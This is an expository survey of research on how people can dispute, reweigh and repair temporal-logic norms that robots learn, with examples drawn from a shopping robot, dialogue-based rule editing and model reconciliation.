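# Letting people dispute, reweigh and repair the temporal-logic norms an agent has learned

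## What a learned temporal-logic norm is and what can be wrong with it

A robot or software agent that works among people has to follow their norms, the legal, social and moral rules about what it must, may or must not do. There are too many to program by hand, and they vary between cultures and over time, as Kasenberg noted in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (2018), so an agent will have to learn many of them from what people do or tell it. One line of research, most of it from the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, stores each norm as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The agent can then cite the formula when someone asks why it acted. The person may answer that the rule is wrong, ranks too high or lacks an exception. What the agent should change in response depends on the parts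 that make up the norm.

### Traces and operators

As an agent acts, its world passes through a series of states. That series, together with the actions between the states, is called a trace. In each state, simple statements called propositions are true or false, such as "the room is clean", "the person is speaking" or "the watch is on the shelf". Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions into formulas using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and four operators for time. Each formula is true or false of a given trace.

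- G φ means that φ holds now and at every later step. "Do not injure people" becomes G ¬injured.
- F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step. "Return the book you borrowed" becomes F returned.
- X φ means that φ holds at the next step. "Stop as soon as someone asks you to" becomes G (asked → X stopped).
- φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does. "Do not talk to people while they are speaking" becomes ¬talk U ¬speaking, applied at every step.

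The rules about injury and interruption are slightly simplified from *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), which uses a simulated vacuum cleaner to study conflicting norms.

The fourth operator is easy to misread, because in LTL φ U ψ also requires that ψ eventually happens. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) uses U in a norm for a care robot: once the patient consents, the robot gives care until she withdraws consent, and once she withdraws it, the robot gives none until she consents again. Taken literally, this formula is false if a patient consents and never changes her mind, however attentive the robot is. In the paper's simulation each signal arrived with probability 0.1 at every step, so a withdrawal was bound to come eventually and the flaw did no harm. But a person who heard only the English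 version would find nothing to dispute.

### The shopping robot

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that goes shopping for its user. The user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot has only enough money for one. It can pick up, put down and buy items, and nothing physically stops it from leaving without paying. The researchers wrote the robot's two rules by hand, so the rules illustrate what a learned norm would look like but aren't evidence that an agent can learn one.

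The rules are in violation enumeration language (VEL), which extends LTL with variables for objects:

1. ⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)), with priority 1
2. ⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o)), with priority 0

This means that the robot must never leave while holding an item it has not bought, and must leave holding as many items as possible. The angle brackets mark o as a "costly" variable, so the rule's violation cost is the number of objects for which the formula fails.

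| What the robot does | Cost under rule 1 (unbought items carried out) | Cost under rule 2 (items left behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one item and leaves with it | 0 | 1 |
| Takes both, pays for one | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves empty-handed | 0 | 2 |

No course of action scores zero in both columns, so the rules conflict. The robot compares scores at the highest priority first, which eliminates taking both items. It then prefers leaving one item behind to leaving two, so it buys one. Buying the watch and buying the glasses score the same, so the rules don't favor either.

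The robot never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy a lower-priority one, but it trades off rules of equal priority at a rate set by their weights. If both rules had the same priority, with weight v on theft and w on leaving things behind, the penalty would be w for buying one item, v for taking both, and 2w for leaving empty-handed. The robot would then steal whenever v was smaller than w. In this shop, a theft weight slightly above w leads to the same behavior as giving the theft rule higher priority, because each stolen item prevents only one item from being left behind. The behavior can differ when one theft prevents many items from being left behind. Suppose taking one unpaid basket would let the robot carry home ten things it had paid for. With equal priority and weights of 5 on theft and 1 on leaving things behind, the robot would steal the basket, because the penalty of 5 is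 smaller than the penalty of 10 for leaving the ten things. Giving the theft rule higher priority would prevent this.

The norms of Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot vacuum cleaner had only weights: 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting, 200 for not damaging itself and 40,000 for not letting a human come to harm. The violation cost of a norm was its weight multiplied by the number of time steps during which the robot suspended it, with later steps slightly discounted. In one scenario, the robot found broken glass while the human was probably on the phone. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, for a violation cost of 200. Interrupting the call with a warning and then leaving the glass for good had a violation cost of 103.96, nearly all of it for the neglected cleaning, so the robot interrupted. By these figures, halving the weight on self-damage would have been enough to make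 it vacuum instead.

### How an agent infers a norm, and how inference fails

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) learn formulas from recorded traces of a demonstrator's behaviour. For each candidate formula, the learner calculates how many time steps it would have to remove for the demonstrator's behaviour to satisfy the formula. It subtracts the corresponding number for an agent acting at random, to rule out trivial formulas that any behaviour satisfies. It also counts the symbols in the formula, since shorter explanations are preferable. A search procedure then combines and mutates formulas and keeps those that no other formula beats on both fit and length, and the designer chooses among them. A separate procedure takes the norms as given and adjusts their weights until the behaviour they would produce resembles the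 observed behaviour.

The two tests were small. In one, the demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state with an action that succeeds one time in a hundred. When the learner used only the states visited, most of the 20 runs returned a formula that is false of every trace, because a demonstrator who nearly always fails looks much like one with an impossible rule. When the learner also used the actions attempted, all 20 runs found the right formula. In the other test, a cleaning robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Every run instead produced "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", which are shorter and fit the robot's behaviour in that room equally well. An agent taught this way would cite an outcome when its teacher had followed a procedure. The more accurate version of the method also took about nine hours on a problem with 77 states.

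Better search would not help if the demonstrators behave badly. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, imagined a shop selling a trinket for 30 dollars that is worth 60 to the agent, with a penalty of 100 for getting caught stealing it. If the chance of getting caught is below about 30 percent, stealing has a higher expected reward than buying. An agent that maximises reward will then steal, and one that learns by watching it will learn to steal. The three authors made this point against reward learning, but added that it holds for any learning of morality by observation. Kasenberg also raised the problem of conflicting norms, where the behaviour the learner sees may be a compromise between two rules that fully obeys neither.

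Good behaviour is also weak evidence of what a norm forbids. A robot that sees a hundred shoppers each buy one thing and leave cannot tell whether the rule forbids theft or forbids carrying two things. *NormGym* (2026) is a simulated test in which a newcomer has to work out a community's hidden norm. It treats compliant behaviour as only narrowing the set of possible norms, and a public sanction as direct evidence of what the community rejects. Its norms are deliberately unfamiliar, so that a language model cannot succeed by recalling customs from its training text.

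### Five things a person may dispute

Suppose the robot learned rule 1 by watching shoppers. It comes home with the glasses, and the user complains that it should have brought the watch too. The robot cites rule 1. The user could have any of five objections in mind.

She may mean that she paid for the watch online yesterday. In that case bought(watch) was true and the robot had it as false. The error can be fixed without any change to the rule, by correcting that value and recomputing, and taking both items then incurs no penalty under either rule. Some disputes that sound factual are about what counts as what. If a signed note at the till counts as buying, the robot may have seen everything correctly and still have the wrong value for "bought". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a 2026 thesis, calls such "counts as" rules constitutive, a term from deontic logic, the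 study of obligation and permission. It separates them from regulative norms, which oblige, permit or forbid. The robot can also be wrong about what was possible in the shop. The Tufts planner assumes perfect knowledge of how actions turn out, and Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz listed this among the assumptions still to drop in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*.

Or she may say that customers of this shop have accounts and pay at the end of the month. That is an objection to the formula, because rule 1 requires payment before leaving, while the duty is only to pay at some point. The replacement has a different temporal structure: ⟨o⟩. G ((leave ∧ holding(o)) → F paid(o)). Rule 2 has a different fault. Kasenberg and colleagues introduced it as a rule for buying everything the user wants, but the formula counts every item on sale. The two agree only because she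 wants both items in the store. If the store also sold an umbrella she didn't want, the robot would count it as one more item left behind. Adding wanted(o) → before the F would fix this.

If the owner gave her the watch as a present, Rule 1 is missing an exception. The rule is still right for every other item, so the repair should keep it in force for them and add the condition ¬gift(o) inside the brackets. Logicians call a norm defeasible if it holds by default but not when a recognised exception applies. To make this change, the agent needs a proposition for gifts, which it may not have.

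She may instead accept both rules and both facts, but say that her father times his medicine by that watch, and that this matters more than whether the shop is paid first. She is then disputing the ranking of the rules, which can be changed with a new priority or weight, leaving the text of rule 1 as it is. However, this also lowers the relative penalty for stealing any other item from any shop. The existing weights also can't favour the watch over the glasses, because rule 2 counts them alike. The agent would first have to split rule 2 into one rule for each item, with separate weights. Some complaints about importance therefore require changing the formula as well as the weights.

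Finally, she may say that the shop gives its goods away, and that the people the robot saw putting money in a box were making donations. Then rule 1 describes a custom rather than an obligation, and the remedy is to withdraw it. This mistake can't be seen in the formula, because LTL has no operators for obligation or permission and so expresses duties, habits and tasks in the same way. Rule 2 is arguably a task rather than a duty, since nobody is obliged to leave a shop with their arms full.

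Inference can produce formulas even when there is no norm to find. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz ran their learner on agents in a small grid world that were pursuing random rewards and following no rules. It still returned formulas, and an agent that obeyed them often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The researchers reasonably count this in the method's favour, since the formulas predict behaviour well. But for someone disputing a rule, it also means that a formula's fit to behaviour is no evidence that anyone is bound by it. Olson, at Northwestern University, raises a related objection to purely empirical norm learners. Because they describe what people do, they have to "get lucky with ethical inputs" before their outputs are ethical. He proposes giving them moral guard rails from the start. There is also no settled account of human norms to check a learner against. In *Requirements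 for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz found no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

Any of the five changes could have led the robot to take the watch that day. They lead to different behavior the next time the robot is in an ordinary shop, where the watch is neither paid for nor a gift. With a corrected fact or a gift exception, the robot leaves the watch on the shelf. With the account rule, it takes the watch and owes the money. If theft now counts as less serious than leaving things behind, or if rule 1 is gone, it takes the watch and owes nothing.

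### Why a formula is easier to edit than a reward, and what that costs

The main alternative to inferring norms is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent watches behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical score for states and actions that the demonstrator appears to maximise. Arnold and colleagues objected that such a function contains no rules that a person could inspect and change. In the shop, the score for leaving with the watch unpaid would combine the worth of the watch, its price and the wrongness of theft, with no separate part where someone could add an exception for presents. In rule 1, that exception is one added condition, and the rest of the rule stays the same. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a later system in which users can add and remove norms in ordinary language and ask what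 a hypothetical change would do. Norms and reward functions differ in degree here, because a reward function built from a few named features can also be edited by hand, and a small edit to a formula can change a great deal of behaviour when the agent plans again with all its rules.

Formulas also handle history better than standard reward functions. A standard reward function depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot represent "give care if the last signal was consent" unless the state records that signal. In the consent simulation, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz found that the reward learner did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 percent of time steps in every one of 500 trials. They granted that adding the patient's current wish to the state solves the problem, but pointed out that a designer who knows which part of the history matters practically knows the norm already. An agent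 that plans with an LTL formula first converts it into a small automaton that records exactly the history the formula needs. However, they did not have their norm learner recover the consent rule, and expected that this would take a long time. The experiment therefore demonstrates a weakness of reward learning, but the claim that norm inference would succeed rests on an argument from principle.

An agent that represents norms as explicit formulas can hold only norms it has the vocabulary for. Someone has to supply the propositions, such as "bought", "gift" or "consent given". Norms that admit of degrees fit badly into formulas. Arnold and colleagues mention kindness to children, which runs from basic decency to extraordinary sacrifice, and counting time steps or objects does not capture that range. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, point out that rigid interpretation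 often misses the purpose of a rule. The vacuum cleaner's planning time also grew exponentially with the number of norms, which rules out even moderately large sets.

An agent may also be able to follow a formula that it cannot put into words. The sentence generator Kasenberg and colleagues built for the shopping robot handles only statements with a single G or F around a plain combination of conditions. The consent rule has an X inside a U inside a G, so a care robot using this generator could obey the rule but be unable to state it in English to a patient who wanted to object.

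## Challenging a cited rule in conversation

To dispute a rule, people have to hear it in words they understand and be able to respond. In 2019, Kasenberg and colleagues made both possible with the shopping robot. Its user can question it about its rules and behaviour, add and remove rules in English, and try out a change before making it. The system keeps the same two hand-written rules and learns none.

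### From a sentence to a formula

When the user says "You must not leave the store", a parser first turns the sentence into a simple logical form. It uses a combinatory categorial grammar, which gives each word a piece of meaning and a category that determines what the word can combine with, so the parser can build the meaning as it works out the structure. A second step converts the logical form into temporal logic, here G ¬leave. This conversion is more complicated for a phrase like "leave the store while holding something", which becomes two conditions about the same moment plus a quantifier for "something". The planner uses only the formula. To reply, a generator turns formulas back into clauses and fits them into templates, with "must" for rules and the past tense for violations.

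Like the robot's sentence generator, the parser handles only rules that, after any quantifiers over objects, apply a single G or F to conditions joined by "and". The user can negate each condition or the whole group, and each condition can mention at most one object. This form can express a rule against talking while someone is speaking, but not a rule against giving one patient another patient's medicine, because that needs a condition linking a medicine to a person.

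The published grammar also has only "for all" and "there exists", and lacks the costly variables used in the robot's own rules. A "for all" version of rule 2 would fail completely if even one item were missing, so a robot with money for one item would have no reason to prefer buying one to buying none. The user could not hear the difference, because the generator reads a costly variable aloud as "every".

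### Asking why

Users can ask "why" questions to find out which rule determined the robot's behaviour. In the algorithm Kasenberg and colleagues published in 2020, the robot turns the question into a formula ψ that describes the behaviour the user asked about, then checks whether ψ is true of what it did. If ψ is false, the robot corrects the premise. For example, when asked why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. If ψ is true, the planner looks for a possible trace on which ψ is false. If there is none, the robot explains why. When asked why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible because it had money for only one item.

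If such a trace exists, the planner adds ¬ψ to the robot's rules at a new top priority level and plans again. The result is a counterfactual trace, the best the robot could have done by its own rules if forced to behave as the question suggests. This works only in a deterministic world, where there is a single alternative trace to compare. Suppose the user asks why the robot did not leave the store while holding everything. If forced to, it would have picked up both items, bought the watch and left without paying for the glasses. That trace breaks the theft rule, so its violation cost is worse than that of the real trip. The robot therefore answers that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules". The user can then ask how it would have done that, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse.

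If she asks why the robot bought the glasses, it compares that trip with a counterfactual one on which it buys the watch, and the two violate its rules equally. The robot replies that the alternative would not have broken more important rules. From this she can tell that none of its rules favours the glasses, so if she wants the watch next time, she has to give it a new rule.

From these answers, she also can't tell whether one rule has higher priority than another or only a larger weight, which she would need to know to argue about importance. The robot tells her that stealing the glasses is worse than leaving the watch behind, but it would give the same answer if the two rules had equal priority and theft had a slightly larger weight. The case of the unpaid basket shows why the difference matters to her.

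Even specialists can get the translation wrong. In one worked example, Kasenberg and colleagues write the question about leaving with everything as "Why ∀x. G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x))?", which means "Why did you leave with nothing?" The robot had left with the glasses, so the algorithm should have rejected the premise, but the example instead gives the answer about more important rules. The formula should begin with ∃x, as it does in their question about buying everything. This may just be a misprint, but a user who saw only the English could not have noticed it.

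People have evaluated the explanations only by reading them. Kasenberg and colleagues showed transcripts to 89 online participants, who rated whether they understood the robot and how it made decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. On both measures of understanding, the full explanations scored higher than a version with vague answers and a version that gave the formulas almost word for word. On trust, they scored clearly higher only than the word-for-word version (p = 0.06 against the vague one). None of the dialogues included a change to a rule. The 2020 paper relies on the same study, and there seems to have been no later trial in which users edit the robot's norms.

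### Adding and removing rules

"You must", "you should" and "you have to" add a requirement, and "you mustn't", "you shouldn't" and "you can't" add a prohibition. "You may" and "you can" remove a prohibition, and "you don't have to" and "you can not" remove a requirement. "Should" therefore has the same force as "must". "You can't leave" forbids leaving, while "you can not leave" removes a requirement to leave.

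In Kasenberg and colleagues' demonstration, the user tells the robot that it must not leave the store, and the robot says "Okay". When she asks for its rules, it now lists three. When she asks which ones it broke, it mentions the watch it left behind and adds that it left the store, although that rule did not exist at the time. So after a direct edit the robot judges its past trip by the new rules but does not plan a new one. It also does not tell her that on its next trip it will never leave the store. She withdraws the rule by saying "You may leave the store".

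The system always places a new rule above the old ones, which can do damage the user does not see. Suppose she says that the robot doesn't have to leave holding everything, regrets it, and says that it must after all. The robot would recite the same two rules as before, but the restored rule would now outrank the rule against theft, so on the next trip the robot would take both items and pay for only one. The researchers list this default among the system's limits and suggest that the robot could show what it would do with the new rule at several priorities and ask which is best.

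To remove a rule, the user has to state it exactly, which makes exceptions hard to express. If the watch was a present, the user would naturally say "You may leave the store while holding the watch", but no rule on the list forbids precisely that. Permission to leave with things the robot has not bought would match rule 1, but would delete it for every item in every shop. The paper proposes approximate matching, or having the robot ask a clarifying question when it is unsure which rule the user means. It also notes that a malicious user could remove any rule.

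A newer system treats permission differently. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, describe SocialBot, a dialogue agent that learns from its users what it may tell others about them. It stores each statement as a separate norm with a time stamp, in a first-order logic without temporal operators, and never deletes one. When two statements conflict, it compares their breadth and their order:

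- A permission that comes later than a prohibition and is narrower creates an exception to it.
- A prohibition that comes later than a permission and is at least as broad cancels it.
- A prohibition that is narrower than a permission, or only partly overlaps with it, wins where the two meet, whichever came first.

The user never has to name the old rule. If the user later allowed the agent to take the watch without paying, the ban would still apply to everything else in the shop.

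The results can still surprise the person who made the rules. In one of Olson and colleagues' test dialogues, a user named Plato forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his juice preferences. The permission covers only juice but applies to everyone, so neither rule falls entirely within the other, and the prohibition wins. SocialBot therefore doesn't tell Socrates about the juice, though Plato may well have thought he had made an exception. SocialBot answered all 1,536 synthetic dialogues as the researchers had labelled them, which shows that it applies the precedence rules correctly, but not that people expect those rules.

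### Trying a change before making it

When a user of the Tufts robot begins a sentence with "suppose" or "let's say", the robot applies the change to its rules hypothetically and plans a new trip. In the demonstration, the user says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The robot replies that it would have left the store and broken no rules. The user then says, "Make it so", and the robot adopts the new set of rules. It does not adopt the hypothetical trip, since the real one is already over.

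If the user had removed the rule directly, the robot would have checked the real trip, on which it bought the glasses, against the one remaining rule and found no violation, so the change would have looked like an improvement. The hypothetical version shows that without this rule, the robot would go to the shop and come home with nothing. The user in the demonstration hears this and adopts the change anyway.

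But the preview covers only one trip to one shop. For example, a user might want the watch because her father times his medicine by it. She says, "Suppose you had to leave the store while holding the watch", and the robot replies that it would have bought the watch and left the glasses. She wants that, so she says "Make it so". The robot then ranks the new rule above its ban on theft, and the next time it is sent for a watch without enough money, it will steal one. To discover this in advance, she would have had to test the new rule on a trip with too little money, and the published system has no command for that.

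The five objections she might have had to rule 1 fare very differently in this system:

| Her objection | Can she make the change? | What the robot would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| She had already paid for the watch online | No, the commands change rules and not facts | Keep the wrong value for "bought" |
| Customers pay at the end of the month | No, the rule needs an F inside a G | Keep demanding payment first |
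| The watch was a present | Yes, by deleting rule 1 and stating a longer rule, if the robot has a word for presents | Obey the longer rule, at top priority |
| The watch matters more than paying first | Only by adding or restating a rule | Place that rule above everything else |
| There is no duty to pay here | Yes, by deleting rule 1 | Stop paying in every shop |

### Correcting a robot while it acts

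These conversations all take place after the trip, but a user who notices the problem while the robot is still in the shop would want to interrupt it. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), at the same laboratory, studied a related problem in *Do this instead*. Their robots respond when a person corrects an instruction she has just given, such as "Go to the Beta desk" followed by "Actually, go to the Alpha desk". These corrections change the robot's goals rather than its norms.

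The robot first has to recognise that the second sentence is a correction and not another task. The parser looks for eleven expressions, including "actually", "no", "sorry", "wait" and "I mean", at the beginning or end of a sentence. These were chosen from a collection of recorded problem-solving dialogues. To avoid false alarms such as "Wait for me to give you the block", the program also checks that the sentence shares some structure with the speaker's previous one. This check suits people who correct themselves, but it would probably miss someone disputing a rule the robot has just cited, because her objection would resemble the robot's sentence and not her own.

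Once it detects a correction, the robot stops. What it does next depends on what it has already changed:

- **Nothing has changed.** The robot replaces the goal. If the correction is incomplete, as in "Actually, use the Beta desk", it searches backwards through its task for something of the same type, finds the Alpha desk and substitutes the new location.
- **The changes suit the new goal.** The robot carries on with a new plan. A robot arm was packing a meal when the operator asked for fries instead of grapes. The peanut butter it had begun with belonged in either version, so there was nothing to undo.
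- **The changes conflict with the new goal.** The robot undoes them first. When the operator switched to a meal without soda, the arm took the soda off the plate and then packed the new meal.

When someone corrects the robot while teaching it a task, the robot also removes the mistaken step from the stored sequence so that it does not repeat the detour every time.

To test whether people interpret corrections as the program does, Thierauf and colleagues gave 30 people 36 questions each and ran the program on the same questions in simulation. The person and the program made the same choice in 997 of 1,080 cases (92 percent). Agreement was lowest, at 79 percent, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where the robot has to return to its starting point before moving up. The participants clicked on pictures and did not work with a moving robot.

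The method assumes that the robot can reverse its actions, but the researchers point out that it cannot unbreak an object or take back something it has said. This is a more serious limit for norms than for packing meals. If the user objects while the robot is holding the glasses at the till, the robot can put them back. If the norm is about interrupting someone or keeping a secret, the objection usually comes too late to undo anything, and the user can only correct the rule. Both Tufts systems build on the same robot software, DIARC, but neither paper describes a robot that replans mid-task because someone has changed one of its norms.

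### Language models as translators

The 2019 parser handles only sentences that its grammar covers. Several recent systems use a large language model to translate sentences into formulas. A model accepts almost any wording, but it can return a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, so in these systems the user checks the result. None of these systems deals with norms that an agent has learned from behaviour.

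*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to extract rules from a user's planning request and translate them into LTL. It then translates the rules back into English and asks the user whether they are right. The user can set how strict each rule should be with a slider, and a model checker, which exhaustively tests a plan against formal rules, reports any violations. In one example, a family counsellor has to bring relatives to a therapy session one at a time without leaving certain pairs alone together. In a study with 12 people, Lee and colleagues compared versions with different features removed and found that model checking improved participants' ratings of the plans, of their control over them and of transparency. This comes closer than the Tufts work to a trial of ordinary people correcting temporal-logic rules, but the participants were correcting mistranslations of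 requirements they had just stated themselves.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot dialogue that handles formulas the Tufts parser could not. The instruction to bring a green plush toy to a whiteboard becomes F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D))), which requires four steps in order. A fixed procedure turns the formula into a list of English statements without using a language model, so the English that the user approves follows directly from the formula. If she finds a mistake, her comment goes back to the language model, which writes a new formula.

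Repeated comments do not always help. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tests such a loop with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds numerical time limits. In one case, a single comment changed "eventually" to "always". In another, the user wanted a robot to stay still for the first 15 minutes after 7:00, pick up food between 7:15 and 7:20, deliver it within two minutes and keep below a speed limit. The first formula required only that the robot be still at some moment in the first 15 seconds. The user kept restating the missing parts, but the model produced the same wrong formula in every round from the fourth to the tenth, when the test ended. A person disputing a complicated norm could likewise find that the system accepts each objection without changing the norm.

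The nearest modern counterpart to "suppose" is the tool presented in *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026). It lets users explore arguments in a different kind of logic, where rules normally hold but can have exceptions. One of its built-in cases is a legal dispute over who owns a baseball. A user describes a new or changed rule in plain English, and a language model proposes a formal version. The program rejects proposals that are malformed or refer to unknown rules, then calls a model a second time to comment on possible mismatches. The user sees the rule both as a sentence and in formal notation, and nothing changes until she applies it.

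When she wants to suspend an existing rule or assumption, the tool first shows her which conclusions would change, and she can then go ahead or cancel. This preview is easier to compute than the Tufts one because it works out which conclusions follow without planning any actions. The baseball case has 38 rules, and the tool recomputes its conclusions in milliseconds. The Tufts previews were demonstrated with only two rules, and the planner's running time grows exponentially with the number of rules. Bowers and colleagues report no user study of their tool.

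## Finding where the agent's rules and the person's rules differ

When a user says that the robot should have brought the watch as well as the glasses, she rejects its decision without saying which belief behind it is wrong. With the Tufts system, she has to find that belief herself by asking "why" and "suppose" questions until she comes across a rule she does not accept. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, have tried to automate this search. Their method, model reconciliation, compares the agent's beliefs with the person's and looks for the smallest set of differences that explains why they disagree about a decision. This research covers beliefs about actions, objects and facts. Nobody seems to have tried the method on norms, learned or hand-written, although the shopping robot's rules are simple enough to show how it would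 work.

### Explaining a plan by changing the person's model

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that planning systems usually explained a plan in terms of their own model, which is little help to a person whose model is different. A model consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with a cost, preconditions and effects. When the robot's plan has the lowest total cost in its own model but not in the person's, an explanation is a set of changes to the person's model that gives the plan the lowest cost there too.

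Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. A person who does not know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so the tucking looks like a wasted step. Telling her only that driving requires a tucked arm makes the robot's plan the best one in her model too. She does not need to be told about the torso, because the tucking action also lowers it.

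An explanation this short can fail once she learns more. Suppose she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. She still does not know that tucking lowers it, so she expects a separate crouching step, and the robot's plan looks wrong to her again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a more robust explanation, the smallest one that no further correction can invalidate. In this case it includes both facts, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it.

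How much either kind saves depends on the problem. In tests on a planetary rover puzzle, one or two changes out of ten differences were enough, while a logistics puzzle with five differences needed four or five changes. The search is also slow. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, when they differed in ten.

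### The same idea in logic

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, replaced the planning models with knowledge bases, which are sets of logical statements, so that the method could explain any conclusion and not only a plan. Write KB ⊨ φ when the statement φ follows from the knowledge base KB. The agent's knowledge base KB_a supports the decision φ and the human's, KB_h, does not: KB_a ⊨ φ and KB_h ⊭ φ. By the definition in Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, an explanation is a pair ⟨ε⁺, ε⁻⟩ of statements to add and statements to remove, such that

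- ε⁺ ⊆ KB_a
- ε⁻ ⊆ KB_h
- (KB_h ∪ ε⁺) \ ε⁻ ⊨ φ

The result must also be consistent, because any statement follows from a contradiction. The first condition keeps the robot honest by letting it tell her only things it believes. The 2020 algorithm looks for an explanation that adds as few statements as possible.

The shopping robot's decision to leave an item behind can be written in this form with three statements. The robot and the user agree that an item has to stay behind (o) exactly when the money is short (¬e) and payment has to come first (p), or o ↔ (¬e ∧ p). They may disagree about the rest.

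| Statement | Robot | User in a dispute about money | User in a dispute about billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: there was enough money for both items | No | Yes | No |
| p: the robot must pay before it leaves | Yes | Yes | No |
| o: one item has to stay behind | Yes | No | No |

In the dispute about money, the user wrongly thinks the robot could have paid for both items. The smallest explanation replaces e with ¬e in her knowledge base. She already accepts that the robot must pay first, so this one change is enough for o to follow for her too.

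The program finds this by trial. It first drops e from her beliefs, because e contradicts what the robot believes. Then it tries adding nothing, and checks whether her remaining beliefs contradict ¬o. They don't, because they leave open the possibility that there was enough money. The program next works out which of the robot's statements would have to be missing for ¬o to remain possible. Any explanation must include at least one of them, and here the only one is ¬e. If there were more statements, the program would collect several such sets and always try the smallest selection that includes a member of each, called a minimum hitting set. Once ¬e is added, her beliefs contradict ¬o, so the search ends. The order of the trials guarantees that no smaller addition would have worked. Finding the smallest explanation is hard in the worst case, because deciding whether there is one of a given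 size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a level above ordinary satisfiability problems.

### When the person is right

In the billing dispute, the user knows how much money the robot had. She also knows that this shop bills its customers at the end of the month, so the robot did not have to pay before leaving (¬p). The same procedure removes ¬p from her knowledge base and adds p. The robot therefore tells her that it had to pay before leaving, which she has just denied. Her statement never enters the search, because the program first resolves contradictions between the two knowledge bases by deleting statements from hers.

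The logic works the same way whether the robot or the user is the explainer. If the user explains and the conclusion to explain is ¬o, the smallest change removes p from the robot's knowledge base and adds ¬p. The difference between the two knowledge bases is the same as before, and so is the size of the change. Vasileiou and colleagues (2024) decide whose knowledge base changes by explicitly assuming that the agent's model is correct, which they consider reasonable because the explanation comes from the agent's perspective. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) defends the same assumption in a footnote, on the grounds that a robot that knew its model was wrong would already have updated it.

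That assumption is reasonable for errors the robot knows about, and it suits the dispute about money because the robot was holding the money while the user was at home. But a learner can be wrong about a norm without any sign of it. If the robot inferred p from shoppers who paid at the till, its evidence does not count against the user, because people who pay early also satisfy a rule that lets them pay late. Starting from p would then assume the point in dispute.

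The assumption is easier to defend under the definition in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), where the human model is the person's estimate of the robot's model. The robot is then a good authority, since it has direct access to the rules it follows, and "I have a rule that I must pay first" corrects a mistaken idea about the robot. This explanation is true and may be useful, but it doesn't answer her objection, because she can know exactly what the robot's rules are and still reject one of them. For a dispute about a norm, the robot needs a separate model of the rules she thinks it should have.

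Chakraborti and colleagues say that the person could negotiate to update the robot's model, and the 2019 paper notes that an explanation may lead to an error report, but neither works out how the robot should respond. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which covers plans for systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change, still describes reconciliation as one-way, bringing the user's model closer to the agent's.

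### Correcting the robot's side too

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that either side starts out correct. The robot and the person each know part of what matters for a shared task, and each predicts how the other will act. Let π^R be the robot's way of acting and π^H(R) the person's prediction of it, and let π^H and π^R(H) be the same with the roles reversed. The two sides exchange explanations in order to minimise

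d(π^H(R), π^R) + d(π^R(H), π^H),

where d measures how far apart two ways of acting are. They stop when both distances fall below a threshold. The person can interrupt at any time, and the robot asks for clarification when she does something it did not expect. A language model then judges which side is missing a fact and supplies it.

This would not be enough for norms, because the formula measures how well each side predicts the other. In the dispute about billing, the user may know that the robot will leave the watch behind, and the robot may know that she would have taken both items. Both distances are then zero, but the two still disagree. The experiment that Moorman and colleagues propose also avoids conflict by design. Participants and robot would host a dinner party, each starting with facts that are correct but incomplete, and the right answer is the union of the two sets. Taking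 the union doesn't work for rules, because a robot that held both "pay before leaving" and "pay by the end of the month" would satisfy both by obeying the stricter one. The user still wouldn't have her watch, even though the robot had accepted her rule.

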